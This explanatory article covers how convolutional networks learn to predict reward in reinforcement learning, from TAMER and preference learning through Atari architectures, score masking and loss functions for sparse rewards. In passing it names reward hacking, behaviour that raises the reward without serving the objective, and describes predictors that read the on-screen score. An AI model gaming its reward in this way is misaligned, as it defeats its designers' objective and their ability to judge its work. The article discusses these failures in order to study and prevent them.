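# Convolutional networks that predict reward: how they are trained, how they guide behaviour, and how they go wrong

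## What is a reward predictor, and why learn one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. In a video game, experimenters can use the score as the reward, but most tasks outside games have no score. For these tasks, a reward predictor can supply the reward. It is a neural network that takes what the program observes, often a game screen or a camera image, and outputs one number that estimates how good the observation is. Many papers call it a reward model. For images, the network is often a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture to detect edges, shapes and objects.

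### One short episode

In a simple platform game, the program that plays, called the agent, receives a screen image (the observation) at each time step and presses one button (the action). Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each button. In this example, the game gives 1 point for a coin and 10 points for reaching the exit, and one run through the level, called an episode, lasts four steps.

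The agent's target is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the 10 points at the exit, three steps away, count as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 at the start. The coin, one step away, counts as 0.9, so the return from the first screen is 8.19. The game and the policy can both involve chance, so the formal goal is to maximise the average return. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

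The table follows the agent through the level partway through its training. The numbers are invented.

| Screen | Policy (button pressed, its probability) | True reward r | Predicted reward r̂ | Return from here | Value estimate V | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | right, 0.70 | 0 | 0.0 | 8.19 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 2. Coin overhead | jump, 0.60 | 1 | 0.9 | 9.10 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
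| 3. Open floor | right, 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.00 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 4. Exit ahead | right, 0.95 | 10 | 9.6 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The reward predictor produces the r̂ column. In this example it receives the screen and the button together, but designs differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) defines predicted reward as a function of observation and action, though in its Atari experiments the predictor receives the last four observations instead.

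A value function differs from a reward predictor because it estimates future return. On screen 3, nothing happens on the open floor, so the reward is 0 and a good reward predictor outputs something close to 0. The value is 9 because the exit is one step further on. Value also depends on the policy. A clumsier policy that often walked away from the exit would have a lower value on the same screen, while the reward for each screen and button would stay the same.

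Many algorithms correct the value function using the temporal-difference error, r + γV(next screen) − V(this screen), which is the difference between a slightly better-informed estimate and the old one. On screen 2 it is 1 + 0.9 × 9.0 − 8.0 = 1.1, so the value estimate of 8.0 was too low and the algorithm raises it. The usual name for this error is "reward-prediction error", which neuroscientists also use for a signal they attribute to dopamine. The name is confusing because a reward predictor has its own error, which on screen 2 is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A perfect reward predictor would leave the temporal-difference error at 1.1, because that error comes from V's estimates. If the agent trains on predicted reward, r̂ replaces r in the formula and the temporal-difference error on screen 2 becomes 1.0.

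The policy column contains only probabilities of pressing buttons, with no estimate of how good anything is. A reward predictor does not select actions, so some other procedure has to turn its output into behaviour.

These distinctions blur somewhat in practice. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a human trainer sends approval or disapproval while watching the agent, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval for that one step. It ignores the discounted future, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences. A model of that kind of feedback therefore partly serves as a value function. Robotics has a similar ambiguity. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds that researchers interpret the single number from a reward model variously as task progress, likelihood of success,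 value, similarity to a goal or distance from it. A progress score for the episode above would climb steadily towards the exit, so it would look much more like the V column than the r̂ column.

### Why learn the reward instead of writing it down?

For many tasks nobody knows what to write. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg: the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which. People can still recognise the behaviour when they see it. The same researchers trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time, using 900 human judgements that took less than an hour to collect. (They gave these judgements themselves; for most of their standard benchmark tasks they hired contractors.)

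The obvious alternative is to recover a reward function from demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning methods do, but this requires someone who can perform the task. That is a problem when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Akrour and colleagues also considered swarms of robots, where the target behaviour belongs to the whole swarm and the expert can neither demonstrate it nor work out what reward an individual robot should receive.

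Even when an expert can write a reward, it may work poorly. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) describe several causes in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and experimenters find these hard to balance. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, seem to call for an infinite penalty, but infinite values break the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. When a task has several goals, the reward also has to weigh them against each other, and the right weights may be unknown.

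In robotics, the formula often exists but needs information that only a simulator has. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, which roboticists call privileged state, so a programmer can compute a reward from the distance between gripper and cube. A physical robot has cameras instead. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) started from 24 simulated manipulation tasks with known reward functions and trained a network to rank states in the same order as those functions, using two camera images and a sentence describing the goal. They wanted a dense reward, one that changes as the task advances. Most robot learning relies on a success flag at the end, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, doesn't show whether an action helped or undid earlier progress.

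Another reason to learn a reward predictor is to save human time. A person could in principle score every step, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, an agent learned to keep level with other cars in the Atari driving game Enduro from 4 million frames of play and roughly 1,300 human judgements, or about one judgement per 3,000 frames. The predictor supplied the reward everywhere else. Overall, they estimate that a separate reward model cuts the human input by a factor of about 1,000.

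A predictor can be useful even when the environment provides a reward at every step, because that reward arrives only after the action. To compare actions before taking any of them, an agent must estimate their rewards. A simple example is the Tetris player that Knox and Stone built in 2008, which planned only one step ahead. The program had the rules of the game, so for each legal move it computed the resulting board and applied its learned reward model to the change in the board. It then chose the move with the highest predicted reward.

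### From objective to behaviour

Learning a reward splits the problem in two. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the halves as learning what to achieve, from a user's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning. A closer look gives five separate things, each of which has to carry over into the next:

1. The true objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has expressed it as a reward.
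2. The true reward, r, is a reward function that would express the objective correctly. Experimenters know it in test environments and usually nowhere else.
3. The labels are what the network trains on: recorded rewards, scores, or people's judgements about which behaviour is better.
4. The predicted reward, r̂, is the network's output.
5. The learned behaviour is whatever policy the agent has after training on r̂.

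Leike and colleagues argue that a true reward exists even for an objective that nobody can write down. If at least one possible history of observations and actions counts as acceptable behaviour, then a function that rewards the agent exactly when its history is acceptable has optimal policies that behave acceptably. They recognise that this is a very weak result. It guarantees that such a function exists, but leaves open whether a network can represent it, whether a reasonable amount of data is enough to learn it, whether the network generalises correctly to new situations, and whether an agent trained on it behaves as the reward specifies. They call a failure of this last kind the reward-result gap.

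Because the reward model and the policy are separate, researchers can also test each one on its own and find out which is causing a problem. But a good result on one link doesn't show that the others hold. Training directly measures how closely r̂ matches the labels, and a close match is evidence about items 3 and 4 only.

### A short history

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is an early system that learned an explicit model of a person's feedback and used it to choose actions. Its first reward model was a weighted sum of features of the Tetris board. By its third game, TAMER was clearing about 66 lines on average, while the best autonomous learner in Knox and Stone's comparison was clearing 5. But a genetic algorithm overtook it with more training, reaching 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. So human feedback sped up early learning, at least in Tetris,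 but didn't lead to better final performance. In a fuller account, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) note that the learned model doesn't need to output the trainer's actual numbers. If it ranks the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer would, an agent that always takes the top-ranked action behaves just as it would with the exact numbers.

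Other researchers dropped numerical feedback and asked only which of two options was better. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalised this approach and built a first version that learned to rank actions. In APRIL, from the same year, the agent demonstrates a whole behaviour, the expert compares it with the best one so far, and the program refits its estimate of the expert's preferences and chooses what to show next. The estimate was again a weighted sum, here of the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster of similar sensor and motor readings. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, getting a car up a hill and a simulated cancer treatment. A 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues divides preference-based methods into those that learn a policy directly, those that learn a model of which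 option the expert would prefer, and those that learn a numerical utility function, from which reward predictors descend.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to images by replacing the hand-built features with deep networks. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots from people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. Short clips let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as APRIL and its successor, which used whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human effort.

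Leike and colleagues turned the method into a research agenda the following year. It assumes that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer is as hard as finding it, but argue that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation. They propose recursive reward modelling for tasks too complex for a person to judge unaided. In this approach, agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. A user training an agent to write a novel would have assistants to summarise the plot and check the spelling. They leave open whether errors build up from one round to the next. Other obstacles they list include the amount of feedback, its coverage of situations the agent has yet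 to reach, reward hacking (behaviour that raises the reward without serving the objective) and outcomes too harmful to allow even once. They say that pursuing the plan would show whether reward modelling scales, but don't claim that it will work.

Much of the recent work on visual rewards is in robotics and relies heavily on vision-language models, which are large networks pretrained on images and text. VLAC (2025) takes images from before and after an action and outputs a signed change in progress. Robo-Dopamine (2025) also predicts relative progress, and it merges several camera views. Its training data covered more than 3,400 hours of manipulation, according to *TOPReward* (2026). Robometer learns from frame-by-frame progress labels and comparisons of whole attempts, according to *ProcVLM* (2026). Recordings of failure are scarce, so some developers create them. *Dream2Reward* (2026) reports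 that ReWiND plays robot recordings backwards to get examples of lost progress. TOPReward requires no reward training. It prompts an existing vision-language model with a question about whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

There is some evidence that scores of this sort help real robots. *Large Reward Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained to copy examples, each weighted by predicted progress, beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all four physical tasks tested, across two robot platforms. Four tasks is a small set, and copying weighted examples is a less demanding use of a predictor than letting an agent search freely for whatever scores highest.

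Krack and colleagues used a much smaller model. They kept a 21-million-parameter image network fixed and trained only a compact output network on top of it, so the model needs little enough computation to run in place of a hand-written reward function. Their image network is a transformer, an architecture that relates patches of an image to one another, and vision-language models generally use transformers too. Convolutional networks are therefore no longer the default for new robot reward models, but both the older and newer designs take images as input and output a number.

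## How does a convolutional network turn images into one number?

The 2017 Atari reward predictor designed by Christiano and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand from pixels to predicted reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues reused the same layers in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), but trained the agent with a different algorithm.

### The input

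Standard Atari preprocessing shrinks each screen to 84×84 pixels and converts it to greyscale, so each pixel becomes one number between 0 and 1. In Q\*bert, where the player scores by changing the colour of blocks, the input would not change if a block's new colour had the same brightness as the old one.

A single image also doesn't show motion, such as which paddle a Pong ball is travelling towards. The preprocessing stacks the four most recent images into one 84×84×4 block, which holds 28,224 numbers. The agent acts about 15 times a second, so the stack covers roughly a quarter of a second. An event from a second ago can't affect the predicted reward unless it changed something that is still on the screen. For tasks where the reward depends on a longer history, Christiano and colleagues suggest a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

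### Four convolutional layers

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the products and a constant called the bias. It then slides the filter to the next patch and repeats the calculation. This sliding operation is called a convolution, and the grid of results is called a feature map.

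A 3×3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Over a uniform patch, the products cancel and the result is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) in its left and middle columns and white (1) in its right column, the result is 3. In a real network, training sets the weights.

In a convolution, each output depends on only a few inputs, and the same weights apply at every location (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). A filter that has learned to detect a ball on the left of the screen will also detect one on the right, without separate examples. Convolution also needs far fewer parameters (weights and biases). The first layer of the Atari network has 3,152, while a layer of the same size with a separate weight for every pair of input and output would need about 305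 million.

The filters in this first layer measure 7×7 and extend through all four stacked images, so they can detect motion. For example, a filter with positive weights on the newest image and matching negative weights on the oldest outputs 0 for a still background and a large value for an object that has just arrived. The layer has 16 filters, so it outputs 16 feature maps, also called channels.

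The stride is the distance the filter moves each time, which is three pixels in the first layer. For an input of width i, a filter of width k and a stride of s, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

o = ⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the first layer this is ⌊(84 − 7)/3⌋ + 1 = 26.

A nonlinearity follows each convolution, here a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Without it, the layers together would compute a single weighted sum of the pixels. The ball's pixels would then add the same amount to the predicted reward wherever the paddle is, so the network could not add reward specifically for the ball touching the paddle.

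Each later layer repeats the process on the previous layer's feature maps, and the fourth produces 16 maps of 7×7. The network flattens these into a list of 784 numbers and passes them to a fully connected layer of 64 units, each with its own weight for every number in the list. The output is a weighted sum of the 64 units' values, plus a bias.

| Layer | Filter and stride | Output | Parameters | Pixels that can affect one unit |
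|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 84×84×4 | 0 | 1×1 |
| Convolution 1 | 7×7, stride 3 | 26×26×16 | 3,152 | 7×7 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5, stride 2 | 11×11×16 | 6,416 | 19×19 |
| Convolution 3 | 3×3, stride 1 | 9×9×16 | 2,320 | 31×31 |
| Convolution 4 | 3×3, stride 1 | 7×7×16 | 2,320 | 43×43 |
| Fully connected | none | 64 | 50,240 | 79×79 |
| Output | none | 1 | 65 | 79×79 |

The total is 64,513 parameters, not counting batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and usually adds two parameters per channel (128 here). These figures assume no padding (a border of zeros around the image), but Christiano and colleagues don't specify the padding. With enough zeros to preserve the borders, the last maps would be 14×14 and the total would rise to about 215,000.

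### What the sizes let the network detect

The last column of the table gives the receptive field, which is the region of the image that can influence one unit. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it:

1 + (6 × 1) + (4 × 3) + (2 × 6) + (2 × 6) = 43.

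A unit in the fourth layer can respond to a pattern up to 43 pixels wide, about half the screen. This is easily wide enough to include a ball meeting a paddle. If two objects are more than 43 pixels apart, only the fully connected layer can respond to their combination.

The usable region is probably smaller than 43×43. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls with distance from the centre of the receptive field, roughly following a bell curve, so most of the influence comes from a fraction of the area.

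Pixels near the border also have less influence. A pixel in the top left corner affects only one of the 49 locations in the final maps, while one at the centre of the screen can affect all 49. Because the output formula rounds down, the filters never reach the last few pixels. The first layer misses two columns on the right, and the second layer misses one column of the first layer's output. As a result, the five rightmost columns and five bottom rows of the screen, which make up 12% of the image, have no effect on the predicted reward r̂. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends padding to prevent a related loss. Ten unpadded 5×5 layers shrink a 240×240 image to 200×200, which removes 30% of its area.

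The fully connected layer holds 78% of the parameters. Its weights are specific to each location, so it can learn that a ball leaving on the left is good and one leaving on the right is bad. But it has to learn each location separately. What it learns about a combination of objects too wide for any convolutional unit to cover doesn't carry over to other parts of the screen.

### Keeping track of position

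Flattening preserves position but requires many weights. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, which reduces the 784 numbers to 16 and the next layer's parameters from 50,240 to 1,088. This works well for detecting whether something, such as an explosion, appears anywhere in the image. But a channel that detects the Pong ball would have nearly the same average whether the ball is at the edge where the player wins a point or the edge where the player loses one. The network could then tell the two cases apart only if other channels encoded another difference between them, such as the ball's direction.

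Spatial softmax is a compromise that outputs coordinates. For each channel, it converts the activation a at row i and column j into a share of the total,

sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(a),

with the sum running over the whole map. The shares add up to 1, so they act as a probability distribution over where the feature is. The layer then computes the average column, Σ sᵢⱼ xⱼ, and the average row, Σ sᵢⱼ yᵢ. The 16 maps of the Atari network would become 16 pairs of coordinates, or 32 numbers.

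Roboticists developed the spatial softmax for policies. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) used it for robots that received their own joint angles but had to find the target object in the camera image. In *Visual Prediction of Priors for Articulated Object Interaction* (2020), Moses, Noseworthy and colleagues applied it to a reward predictor. Their simulated robot had to work out how to move unfamiliar sliders and doors, and the reward was the distance moved. The network didn't learn useful features when the convolutional layers were connected directly to a fully connected layer, so the researchers added a spatial softmax in between. The position of a door's handle indicates which way the door opens, which may be why coordinates helped so much.

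Spatial softmax assumes that each channel detects one thing in one place. If a channel responds equally to objects in columns 2 and 6, the average is column 4, where there may be nothing. If it responds to nothing, the average is the centre of the image, which looks like a real detection. *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015) handled missing features by also estimating whether each one was present, and used that estimate to smooth the coordinates over time. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) finds that spatial softmax helps robot policies slightly in familiar scenes but does poorly in unfamiliar ones. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (2026) still uses it as a comparison, showing its coordinates alongside the output of a newer pooling method on three real robot tasks.

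### Action and output

Ibarz and colleagues tried giving the network the agent's action as well as the images, but left the action out because it didn't improve performance. They don't explain why it didn't help, but a plausible reason is that Atari events that earn points soon show up on the screen, so the button press adds little information.

Moses and colleagues give their network both an image and an action. Their robot has to choose between many possible pushes based on one image of a door, so it needs a separate predicted reward for each push. The network encodes the image and the action separately, joins the two encodings, and passes the result through further layers.

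The last design choice is the form of the output. The Atari network has a linear output, so r̂ can be any positive or negative number. A success classifier instead passes its last number, z, through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to get a probability between 0 and 1. This is easy to interpret when a task is either done or not, but it gives nearly the same value to all states that are far from success. Values of −4 and −6 become 0.018 and 0.002, so an agent gets almost no extra reward for moving from the worse state to the better one. Some systems remove even that difference. RLinf, a software framework that trains robots by reinforcement learning, has a setting that replaces any probability below a threshold with 0. The example in its *Reward Model Guide* sets the threshold at 0.5.

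### Why hide the score?

Atari games display the score on the screen. A network that receives four consecutive images could predict the reward by detecting changes in the digits, without learning anything about the game. That would defeat the purpose of the experiment, because the games stand in for tasks that have no score display. Christiano and colleagues therefore painted the score area black in all seven of their games. They also hid the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The speedometer is nearly a score display, since Enduro awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed.

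The agent can learn about the objective in other ways too. If an episode ends when the player dies, the agent can learn from the ending that dying matters, so Christiano and colleagues also hid lost lives and episode endings from it.

There is some direct evidence that networks use the score. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined trained predictors with saliency maps, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. A predictor trained on Seaquest depended most on the score display, and removing the score made its output noisy. A predictor trained on Breakout didn't show this dependence, so the problem varies between games. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which learned rewards from ranked demonstrations, masked both the score and the number of lives, partly out of concern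 that the network might just count the digits in the score.

The mask should cover the same area in the human demonstrations and in the agent's own play. When Ibarz and colleagues accidentally masked slightly different areas, the agent's score fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Masking is also easy to leave out. *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial for the software library imitation, builds a convolutional reward network on four stacked frames, and its code doesn't mask the score.

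### From small networks to pretrained ones

The Atari network starts from random weights, so it has to learn how to process images from only a few thousand labels. Ibarz and colleagues tried starting with convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, but this helped only slightly, and only on a few games. Sharing weights between the reward predictor and the policy made training unstable.

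Pretraining has since become much more useful for robots, whose camera images resemble the photographs used in pretraining far more than Atari screens do. Krack and colleagues use DINOv3 as their fixed, or frozen, transformer. It cuts each 512×512 image into 1,024 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers, which go to a small trained output network called the head. The head uses the numbers for every patch rather than the transformer's single summary of the whole image, because the reward depends on where objects are. The second camera view helps when one object hides another. Both images come from the same moment, so unlike the Atari network, this model has no information about motion.

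Freezing the transformer leaves only the head to train on the labels. But if the frozen network discards a detail the task depends on, the head can't recover it.

Video-language models evaluate short sequences of frames. RLinf's guide describes one based on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, about 60,000 times as many as the Atari network. It receives five frames from each of two cameras and classifies the recent trend as positive, negative or unclear, which the software converts into rewards of 1, −0.2 and 0.

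Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer can relate distant objects in its first layer, because that layer can compare every image patch with every other. But it has to learn from data which patches are relevant to each other, so it usually needs far more training images. Convolution's assumptions replace some of that data, and remain useful when labels are few and the camera doesn't move.

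Robot success classifiers often fit that description. Alongside the Qwen model, RLinf offers a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 main layers and shortcut connections between them. In the example configuration, it starts from random weights, takes one 128×128 image and outputs the probability of success. A single image can show that a cube is on its target, but not whether the cube is resting there or sliding past.

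Small convolutional networks are also still used in world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. In DreamerV3, a convolutional encoder compresses each image, a recurrent network combines the result with a memory of earlier steps, and a small fully connected network predicts the reward from the combined state. The memory serves the same purpose as frame stacking in the Atari network.

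## How is the network trained when the reward is recorded?

A new network's weights are random, so its first outputs are meaningless. If the environment records a reward at every step, as an Atari game does, training is ordinary supervised regression. The program gives the network an image, compares the output with the recorded reward, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

### The training loop

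The dataset is a list of pairs (x, r), where x is the stack of images, plus the action if the network takes one, and r is the reward at that step. The standard loss is the squared error, (r̂ − r)², averaged over a batch of pairs. For one pair, the gradient with respect to a weight w is

2(r̂ − r) × ∂r̂/∂w,

which is twice the error multiplied by how strongly the weight affects the output. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for a frame that paid 1. The output bias adds directly to r̂, so its gradient is 2 × (−0.5) × 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the bias goes up by 0.01 and the prediction moves slightly towards 1. All the other weights change by the same rule.

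```
split the recorded episodes: 90% training, 10% held out
best_error = infinity; failures = 0
repeat:
    draw a batch of pairs (x, r) from the training episodes
    r_hat = network(x)
    loss = average of (r_hat - r)^2
    weights = weights - learning_rate * gradient(loss)
    every 1,000 batches:
        error = average of (r_hat - r)^2 on the held-out episodes
        if error < best_error:
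            best_error = error; save the weights; failures = 0
        else:
            failures = failures + 1
until failures = 5
restore the saved weights
```

The error on held-out episodes shows whether the network generalises or has only memorised its training images. The data should be split by episode because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A random split of frames would put near-copies of the training images in the held-out set and make the error look too low. The held-out error also determines when training stops, so an unbiased final measurement needs a further set of episodes not used for training or stopping.

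### The best prediction is an average

Two frames can look the same and pay different rewards. Let m be the average reward among all frames that look like x, written E[r | x] and called the conditional mean. For any prediction c,

E[(c − r)² | x] = (c − m)² + Var(r | x).

This follows from writing c − r as (c − m) + (m − r) and expanding the square. The cross term, 2(c − m)(m − r), averages to zero because m is the average of r. The other terms average to (c − m)² plus the variance of r, which doesn't depend on c, so the loss is smallest when c = m. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same optimum from statistics, where minimising squared error is maximum-likelihood estimation if the targets scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width.

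Suppose two situations look identical to the network. The first makes up 80% of cases and has a reward of 0, and the second makes up 20% and has a reward of 10. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, a reward that never occurs. Its expected squared error is 16, compared with 20 for predicting 0 and 80 for predicting 10. More training can't reduce the error below 16, because that is the variance of the reward.

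Whether a prediction of 2 is useful depends on where the 20% comes from. If it is pure chance, like a hidden dice roll, then 2 is what an agent that maximises average return needs, because average return is the sum of the average rewards at each step. But the 20% may reflect the skill of whoever collected the data. If a clumsy player gets a block into a bin one time in five, and the images don't show whether the block went in, the network predicts 2 for every attempt. A better agent that succeeds three times in five earns 6 on average, but a network that is no longer being trained still predicts 2.

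### When almost every reward is zero

Consider a game that pays 1 on 1% of frames and 0 on the rest. A network that ignores the image and always outputs 0.01 has a mean squared error of

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099.

This network has learned nothing about the game, even though its error is below 0.01. An error is only meaningful when compared with a baseline. Here the variance of the rewards is 0.0099, so a useful predictor's error must be well below that. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016) makes a comparison of this kind on five Atari games, using a baseline that draws rewards at random with each game's overall frequencies. Reporting the error separately for rewarded and unrewarded frames also reveals this kind of failure.

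Rare rewards slow down learning as well. With 32 frames in a batch, about 72% of batches contain no reward at all.

Uncertain timing makes this worse. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found in *DreamSmooth* that DreamerV3, the world-model agent described in the previous section, failed to predict most of the reward sources in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They suspect that squared error encourages this. In one of their robot tasks, a large reward arrives on the frame when a block first touches a bin, and the camera can't show exactly when that happens. If the reward is 1, predicting it one step early gives a total squared error of 2, 1 for the false alarm and 1 for the miss, while predicting 0 throughout gives only 1. A network that can't tell which of five frames will carry the reward should output the conditional mean, 0.2 on each, which gives a total of 0.8. But this is such a small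 improvement over predicting 0 that there is little pressure to learn it.

Squared error can't fully explain the missed rewards, because DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor with a classification loss. Size isn't the problem either, since Lee and colleagues enlarged the reward network from 4 layers of 768 units to 6 layers of 1,280 with negligible effect. The missed rewards did affect behaviour. In RoboDesk, a set of simulated desk tasks that the robot must complete in order, the predictor did not reliably detect completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after learning the first.

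### Changing the training data

**Balanced sampling** draws rewarded frames more often. If they make up half of each batch, the network can no longer get a low error by always outputting the same number, since the best constant has a mean squared error of 0.25. This doesn't bias the prediction when the image fully determines the reward, because the average of identical values doesn't depend on how often they are drawn. When the image leaves the reward uncertain, it inflates the prediction. Raising the share of rewarded frames from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds of a reward by 99. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of 10 points would appear to be a 96% chance, raising the prediction from 2 to 9.6. If there are only two possible rewards, dividing the predicted odds by 99 corrects the bias.

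Lee and colleagues tried a milder version on RoboDesk that, half of the time, drew a sequence containing a sparse reward. This method outperformed ordinary DreamerV3, so imbalance is part of the problem. However, someone has to decide which rewards to oversample.

**Reweighting** keeps the sampling unchanged and multiplies the loss on rewarded frames. With equivalent weights, it has the same optimum as balanced sampling and therefore the same bias, but the training steps are less even because one rare frame can outweigh the rest of its batch. Increasing the weight on the whole reward loss makes reward prediction matter more relative to the model's other training objectives, but does not change the relative weight of rare and common rewards. *HarmonyDream* (2023) reports that DreamerPro, another world-model agent, multiplies its whole reward loss by 1,000 by default.

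**Clipping** limits the size of rewards. The 2016 Atari study reduced every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so that games with very different scoring systems had the same scale. But clipping changes the objective. In the platform game from the first section, the coin and the exit would both give a reward of 1, so an agent would choose collecting two coins over reaching the exit.

**Smoothing**, Lee and colleagues' own remedy, spreads each reward over neighbouring time steps while preserving the total. With their Gaussian setting, a reward of 1 becomes a low hump that peaks at about 0.13. Predicting the hump one step early gives a total squared error of about 0.005, compared with about 0.094 for omitting it, so an approximate guess is now much better than none. Smoothing worked better than oversampling on RoboDesk, and it also helped in tasks with a simulated robot hand and an earthmoving vehicle.

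In Crafter, Gaussian smoothing improved the detection of rewards in 15 of 19 subtasks, but the agent performed worse than with no smoothing. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives are the cause. Gaussian smoothing moves part of each reward to before the event, so the network has to predict rewards before they occur and sometimes predicts ones that never arrive. They prove that smoothing over past rewards alone preserves the optimal policy if the state includes the history, but this guarantee doesn't cover smoothing that uses future rewards. Smoothing also can't help an agent that rarely finds a reward. *SLOPE* (2026) reports no significant gain from adding it to MoDem, another model-based agent, on difficult robot manipulation tasks.

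### Other losses

The alternatives to squared error lead to different outputs when the reward is uncertain. The table shows the best output under each for the earlier example, in which the reward is 0 points with 80% probability and 10 points with 20%.

| Loss | Best output | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | Rewards of known, moderate size | One very large reward can dominate training |
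| Absolute error | 0 | Records with many gross errors | Predicts 0 for any reward with a probability below half |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.25 | Records with a few gross errors | Underestimates rare, large rewards |
| Squared error after symlog | 0.62 | Predictable rewards of very different sizes | Underestimates large rewards that are random |
| Two-hot classification | 2 | Random rewards, or rewards of unknown scale | Needs a set of bins |
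| Sign classification | 20% chance of "positive" | Only the presence of a reward matters | Discards its size |
| Binary digits | 0, from the likelier value of each digit | Whole-number rewards without randomness | Similar numbers can have very different digits |

The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it, which limits the influence of any one example. In the table's example, the zeros pull the prediction down with a force of 0.8r̂ and the tens pull it up with a force of at most 0.2, so the two balance at a prediction of 0.25. Limiting the influence of the tens is useful if they are recording mistakes, but when rewards are sparse, the rare large values are what the network needs to learn. In the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) say that Huber and absolute losses stall learning on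 large targets, while squared error can diverge.

One of their solutions is to compress the target with

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1),

train on squared error, and reverse the compression afterwards. This turns 10 into 2.40 and 1,000 into 6.91, and barely changes values near 0. But the network now averages the compressed rewards. In the example, 20% of 2.40 is 0.48, which converts back to 0.62.

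Hafner and colleagues use classification for targets that may be random, including rewards. The network assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of values, called bins, and its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bins. A two-hot target divides each recorded reward between the two nearest bins. With bins at 0, 5 and 10, a reward of 4 becomes 20% on 0 and 80% on 5, which averages to 4. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, where q is the target probability of each bin and p is the predicted one. It is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. If the reward is 10 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise, the prediction is then the conditional mean, 2, and the bin probabilities also show that the reward is either 0 or 10.

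This loss makes the size of a training step independent of the size of the reward. With squared error, the gradient at the output is 600 when the network predicts 0 for a reward of 300, and 6 for a reward of 3. With two-hot targets, the gradient for each bin is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it never exceeds 1. DreamerV3 spaces its bins exponentially, out to about 485 million in each direction, so that one configuration can handle any task. At that range, a tiny excess of probability on an outer bin produces an enormous prediction. Hafner and colleagues found that large predicted rewards at the start of training could delay learning, and they fixed this by initializing the output weights to zero. All bins are then equally likely at first, and the positive and negative ones cancel.

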